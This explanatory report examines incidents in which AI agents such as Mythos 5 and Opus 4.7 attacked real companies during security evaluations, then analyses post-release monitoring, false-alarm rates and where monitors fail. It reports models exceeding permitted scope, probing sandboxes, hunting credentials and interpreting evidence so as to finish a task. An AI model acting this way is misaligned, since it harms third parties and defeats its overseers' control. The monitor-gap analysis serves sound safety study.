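The two cases discovered fastest came to light through security monitoring, and the rest through searches of old records. Those searches might not have happened without the Hugging Face intrusion. It prompted OpenAI to search its records, and OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to do the same. If the agents had attacked only organisations that didn't notice, the January and June breaches might still be unknown.

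When the cluster of disclosures appeared in the summer of 2026, companies were looking for unauthorised actions by AI agents much harder than before, so the cluster doesn't show that agents suddenly began to misbehave more often. More capable models may also have contributed to the disclosures.

The table also leaves out many lesser-known cases. Jose and Thomas mention that Google and Meta have disclosed incidents too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' investigations.

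### What earlier tests had shown

Anthropic had already described milder forms of the behaviour in its system cards. Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched a computer's running programs for users' passwords and other credentials. Claude Fable 5 had fixed prices in a simulated business, justifying a practice it had earlier called unethical. A careful reader of these cards could have predicted that a Claude model might rationalise breaking a rule to finish a task. But Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not warn of misconduct as severe as the break-ins.

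Tests of Mythos 5 itself also showed a faint signal. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with extra exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting around a legitimate obstacle. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably made the model less aligned.

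After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task that a model could complete only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. At that rate, two runs of Mythos 5 would have a 97% chance of producing at least one such action. Anthropic had never before run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

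Like the results of other automated audits, these percentages do not predict how a model will behave in use. The test situation is also fake, so a model that concludes this is correct.

It is also unclear how well the simulation ranks models, because two tests based on the same incidents ranked Opus 4.7 and the newer Opus 5 in opposite orders. In the simulation, Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, took severely harmful actions in 22% of runs, a smaller share than Opus 5. But when Anthropic had models continue the record of Opus 4.7's real attack, Opus 5 held back on the next step almost half the time and Opus 4.7 only about 17% of the time. The difference in the simulation may be due to chance.

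Anthropic also simulated parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight production models attacked, including Mythos 5. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs. A developer who had written only this scenario would have considered Mythos 5 safe.

### Faulty tests or faulty models

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its instructions misled Claude about the internet and did not specify which systems were off limits, so Claude could arguably have believed that everything it found was part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still blames the evaluation supply chain, because one supplier had built all four environments.

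Other commentators focus on the models' conduct. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's tests "genie behavior". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the technical report, OpenAI regards the intrusion in its own case as much a failure of alignment as of security.

By September, Anthropic had largely adopted this view. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Its researchers had edited the record of Mythos 5's attack to make it clearer that the internet was real, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might do real harm but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown only individual pieces of the original evidence were much more likely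 to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it finish the task.

The same method undermined one of the more hopeful findings from July. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, the internal one, stopped on its own once it identified its target as real. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

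Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. When the researchers added clues that it did not have permission, it attacked much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident.

Both explanations are partly right. Properly cutting the environments off from the internet would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, whatever the models' tendencies. But UK AISI ran seven models in the same evaluation, and Mythos 5 took nearly all the unsanctioned actions. Mistakes in the task sometimes led the agents to think no permitted solution existed, but some took unsanctioned actions even when they had the information to succeed legitimately.

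A developer who blames only the environment will check its network connections and may still release a reckless model. Blaming only the model can also fail, because even thorough tests may never create a situation that brings out the recklessness. Anthropic has since added the new scenarios to its pre-release tests, along with monitors that halt a run if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

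## What monitoring after release can and cannot detect

Developers also monitor released models, which are used far more than in any test. They run automatic classifiers on traffic, review samples of conversations, summarise many conversations at once and collect reports from users.

### How developers watch a model in use

A traffic classifier scores how likely each exchange is to be harmful. Anthropic uses such classifiers to block answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage system that uses less compute. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every exchange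 with almost no extra compute. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model scores it too, and the system combines the two scores.

When the researchers ran this system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it, and none found one method that got the protected model to answer all eight dangerous test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. The first version added 23% to the cost of running the model. Applied to that figure, the savings that Cunningham and colleagues report imply an overhead of roughly 1%.

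Anthropic also flags conversations for later review without blocking them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which Claude answers the user and then immediately assesses the conversation. Claude records whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. The system has covered a large portion of Claude's traffic since June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Each assessment takes about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to computing costs, according to *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.

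On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both missed does not count as an error.

A review of samples can catch some of a classifier's mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review Anthropic carried out after discovering that its weapons classifiers had not been running on the platforms its contractors used. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 picked at random from the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. By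 the rule of three, 30 clean transcripts still allow for misuse in up to about a tenth of the 378. The review would also have missed any serious cases that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

Summaries let staff study patterns without reading individual conversations. Anthropic began piloting a tool for this, called Insights, with outside researchers in February 2026. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. The tool counts the multiple-choice answers and groups the open-ended ones by similarity, and Claude describes each group. For models that operate a computer, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a system that also summarises the summaries. The second round of summaries could reveal a harm that no single conversation would, such as hundreds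 of accounts each writing one fake review.

Summaries can also expose private information. *CanaryBench* (2026) gives the example of a summary that leaks someone's email address alongside the topic of anxiety medication side effects. A developer can reduce this risk by leaving out very small groups, but the rarest harms are likely to be in those groups.

User reports can reveal problems that a classifier cannot recognise. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collected harms from social media and assigned 74,000 posts to privacy. In some of these posts, people complain about doctors entering patients' details into AI tools without consent. The doctor's request would look like routine paperwork to a classifier, and the patient may never have used the tool. Outsiders can also notice security failures. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had been using its models,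 including Claude Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work, through a route that had been open for several weeks.

### Why most flags are false alarms

The base rate is how often an event occurs among all cases examined. When it is very low, even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms. Let π be the base rate, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless messages that it flags. The precision, or share of flags that are real, is

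precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a billion messages include 1,000 harmful ones, and a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It catches 950 of the harmful messages and flags about a million harmless ones, so its precision is

950 / (950 + 999,999) ≈ 0.095%

After release, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the detector's flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, 99.9% of its flags would be correct, so a developer who looked only at the test would greatly underestimate the share of false flags.

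Test results can also be a poor guide to the false-alarm rate. In 2025, Anthropic tested a classifier it had developed with the US government for conversations about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful queries and raised no false alarms. If such a test included 1,000 harmless queries, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3 million false alarms in a billion messages.

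One remedy is to look where harm is more common. Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules. If 1 in 1,000 of these users' messages were harmful, the detector in the example would have a precision of 49%. This doesn't help detect people who misuse a model once or open a new account each time.

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic has a classifier that detects possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and directs the user to support, so a false alarm does little damage. Blocking a harmless request is more of a nuisance. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable 5's safety filters reacted even to the question "What is protein?"

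### Adding a second grader

A developer can send the flagged messages to a second, more expensive grader. If the second grader has the same error rates as the first, it keeps about 900 of the 950 real cases and only about 1,000 of the million false alarms. Nearly half of the remaining 1,900 flags are real cases.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, explains this gain in terms of odds. Each grader multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by s/f, which is 950 in this example:

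(1 / 999,999) × 950 × 950 ≈ 0.9

That is about nine real cases for every ten false alarms. The multiplication is valid only if the two graders err independently. If both graders flag a chemistry student's homework as dangerous for the same reason, the second will not correct the first. The table assumes that the second grader repeats some of the first one's false alarms and judges everything else independently.

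| Share of false alarms repeated | Real cases left | False alarms left | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 1% | 900 | 11,000 | 7.6% |
| 10% | 900 | 101,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 900 | 1 million | 0.09% |

Even a 1% overlap in graders' failures removes most of the benefit of combining them. *Agentic Security* warns that graders from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and that two prompts to one model amount to a single, slower detector. Graders that use different information should do better. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes, which read a model's internal activity, seemed to pick up signals that their text classifiers missed.

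A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the model it watches. Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of the break-ins. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Self-assessment might have a similar weakness, since a model that misses the danger in a request while answering it may miss it again a moment later. But self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so it doesn't make all the same errors they do.

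The cost of the second stage depends on how many messages the first one passes on. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), a study of factory inspection, gives the formula:

share passed on = πs + (1 − π)f

When π is tiny, this is almost equal to f, so the second grader's workload depends on the first grader's false alarms and hardly at all on how rare the harm is. An earlier two-stage system by Cunningham and colleagues passed about 10% of traffic to the second grader. The first grader cost a third as much per exchange as the second but checked every exchange, so it accounted for about 77% of the total cost.

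The first grader also limits what the whole system can find, because nobody rechecks what it clears. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a lightweight screen for detecting pop-ups on web pages and found that halving the number of pages passed to the full detector meant missing about a third of the real pop-ups. The screen ranked pages poorly, so no threshold worked well. The researchers recommend running the full detector on every page when a miss would have serious consequences, but this is much harder to do for a billion messages than for the study's 2,364 pages.

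### How many flags people can read

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag can read about 96 in an eight-hour day. A company with a billion messages a day would need over 10,000 reviewers to read a million daily flags, but only about 20 to read 1,900. The size of the team therefore often determines the threshold for flagging, and cases that score just below it go unread even when the detector has detected something.

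For years, computer security teams have missed real threats because they started as low-priority alerts. *One Missed Threat Per Week* (The Hacker News, 2026) draws on a security vendor's analysis of more than 25 million alerts. It estimates that an average organisation, which gets about 450,000 alerts a year, fails to investigate about 54 such threats. The vendor has an interest in making the problem look serious, but the mechanism would be the same for AI companies. OpenAI has acknowledged that when its filters failed to block content, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI responded by adjusting the thresholds.

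Random sampling is unlikely to find very rare harms. If 1,000 of a billion messages are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing one. Checking what the detector misses is even harder. If it misses 50 harmful messages, reviewers would have to read about 60 million unflagged ones for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A developer can therefore estimate precision by reading flagged messages, but has no practical way to measure sensitivity to rare harms in real traffic.

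Developers instead measure sensitivity on cases they already have. According to Business Standard, OpenAI tests its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a detector for psychological risk factors, recommends using synthetic conversations and outside collections so that staff don't have to routinely read private ones. It cautions that a detector's probabilities may not stay accurate on live traffic, which means distribution shift can affect the monitor as well as the model.

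### Harms outside the monitored text

Under some business customers' contracts, Anthropic does not retain their conversations, which makes misuse spread over many requests hard to notice. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public trial of a system that looks for such misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

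A developer may also be wrong about what it monitors, so a low number of flags is reassuring only if somebody has checked that the detectors are running. The contractor platforms had no working weapons classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges on them. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of flags, so nothing reached reviewers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report, and it now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere.

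Even complete records contain only what people typed and what the model did. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* stresses that a flag is not evidence that any particular user was harmed. An ordinary-looking conversation can also precede an injury that the developer never hears about.

Detectors are usually best at finding harms that people already know about. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. About 84% came from matching files against known material, and 13% from a classifier designed to recognise new material. Because known files are much easier to detect, these percentages don't show how much of all such material is already known.

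Self-assessment relies less on a list of known threats. Prothom Alo reports that researchers removed certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still recognised 90% of those threats. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about harms that nobody has described, because the remaining training data will have covered fraud and hacking.

In August 2026 alone, self-assessment also found more than 100,000 cases related to child sexual abuse linked to one customer, several times the number of reports from the previous half-year. The two counts may use different units, but such a large difference is still a reason not to treat detections as a count of harms, because a new detector can change the total without any change in how people use the model.

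### What monitoring does better than testing

Monitoring covers far more conversations than any test could, and they come from real users rather than invented scenarios. OpenAI estimates a rate equal to about 100,000 messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania in every billion ChatGPT messages. That is enough to compare how a model responds to different kinds of people, or after 50 exchanges instead of 5. Monitoring also continues when users change what they ask or a company connects the model to a new tool.

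With enough cases, a developer can correct its earlier forecasts. Suppose it predicted before release that 1 message in 10 million would be harmful. After a billion messages, the two independent graders have flagged 1,900. Reviewers read a random 200 of these and find that 95 are harmful, which suggests that about 900 of the 1,900 are. The developer estimates that the graders together catch about 90% of harmful messages, so it divides 900 by 0.9 and gets a total of 1,000, or 1 in a million. This is ten times the forecast. Given chance error in the reviewers' sample, the total could be between roughly 860 and 1,150, but if the graders actually catch only 45% of harmful messages, it would be about 2,000.

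Reviewing the flags is essential because their number alone is almost useless for measuring a harm this rare. The first grader would raise about 950 more flags if the number of harmful messages doubled, but 100,000 more if its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because students had returned to chemistry courses.

Outsiders usually can't make these calculations. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for the yearly number of conversations in which American users seek support and a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. It found no public source with complete figures for these conversations or for all conversations in which users seek such support. Independent researchers therefore depend on the rates that companies choose to publish.

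### How much harm happens before detection

The simplest estimate of the harm a failure does before somebody stops it is

harm = rate × exposure per day × days until the fix

The delay itself depends on the rate, because a developer may need several cases before it recognises a pattern. Let r be the harm rate per conversation, N the number of conversations a day, d the share of harms that the developer recognises, k the number of recognised cases it needs, and T the number of days it then takes to fix the problem. On average,

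harm = k/d + r × N × T

The rate does not appear in the first term, so a rarer failure does about the same total damage before the developer notices it, though noticing takes longer. The table shows an example in which the model has 10 million conversations a day, the developer needs three recognised cases to notice a failure, and a fix takes two weeks.

| Harm rate | Share recognised | Days until noticed | Harms before that | Harms during the fix | Total |
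|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 5% | 6 | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 0.6 | 6 | 140 | 146 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5% | 60 | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% | 6 | 6 | 14 | 20 |

A faster fix would prevent the most harm from the more common failure, but better detection matters more for the rarer one. Detection also mattered more in the case of the contractors' unauthorised access, which Anthropic did not notice for weeks but contained within 90 minutes of learning about it.

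If a single case would be a catastrophe, even a developer that recognises every case and acts on the first will be too late. It would have to act on a near miss or block the dangerous answer before the user receives it. Classifiers that run while the model writes can block such answers, but they also block some harmless requests. Self-assessment currently only flags a conversation for review after the model has answered.
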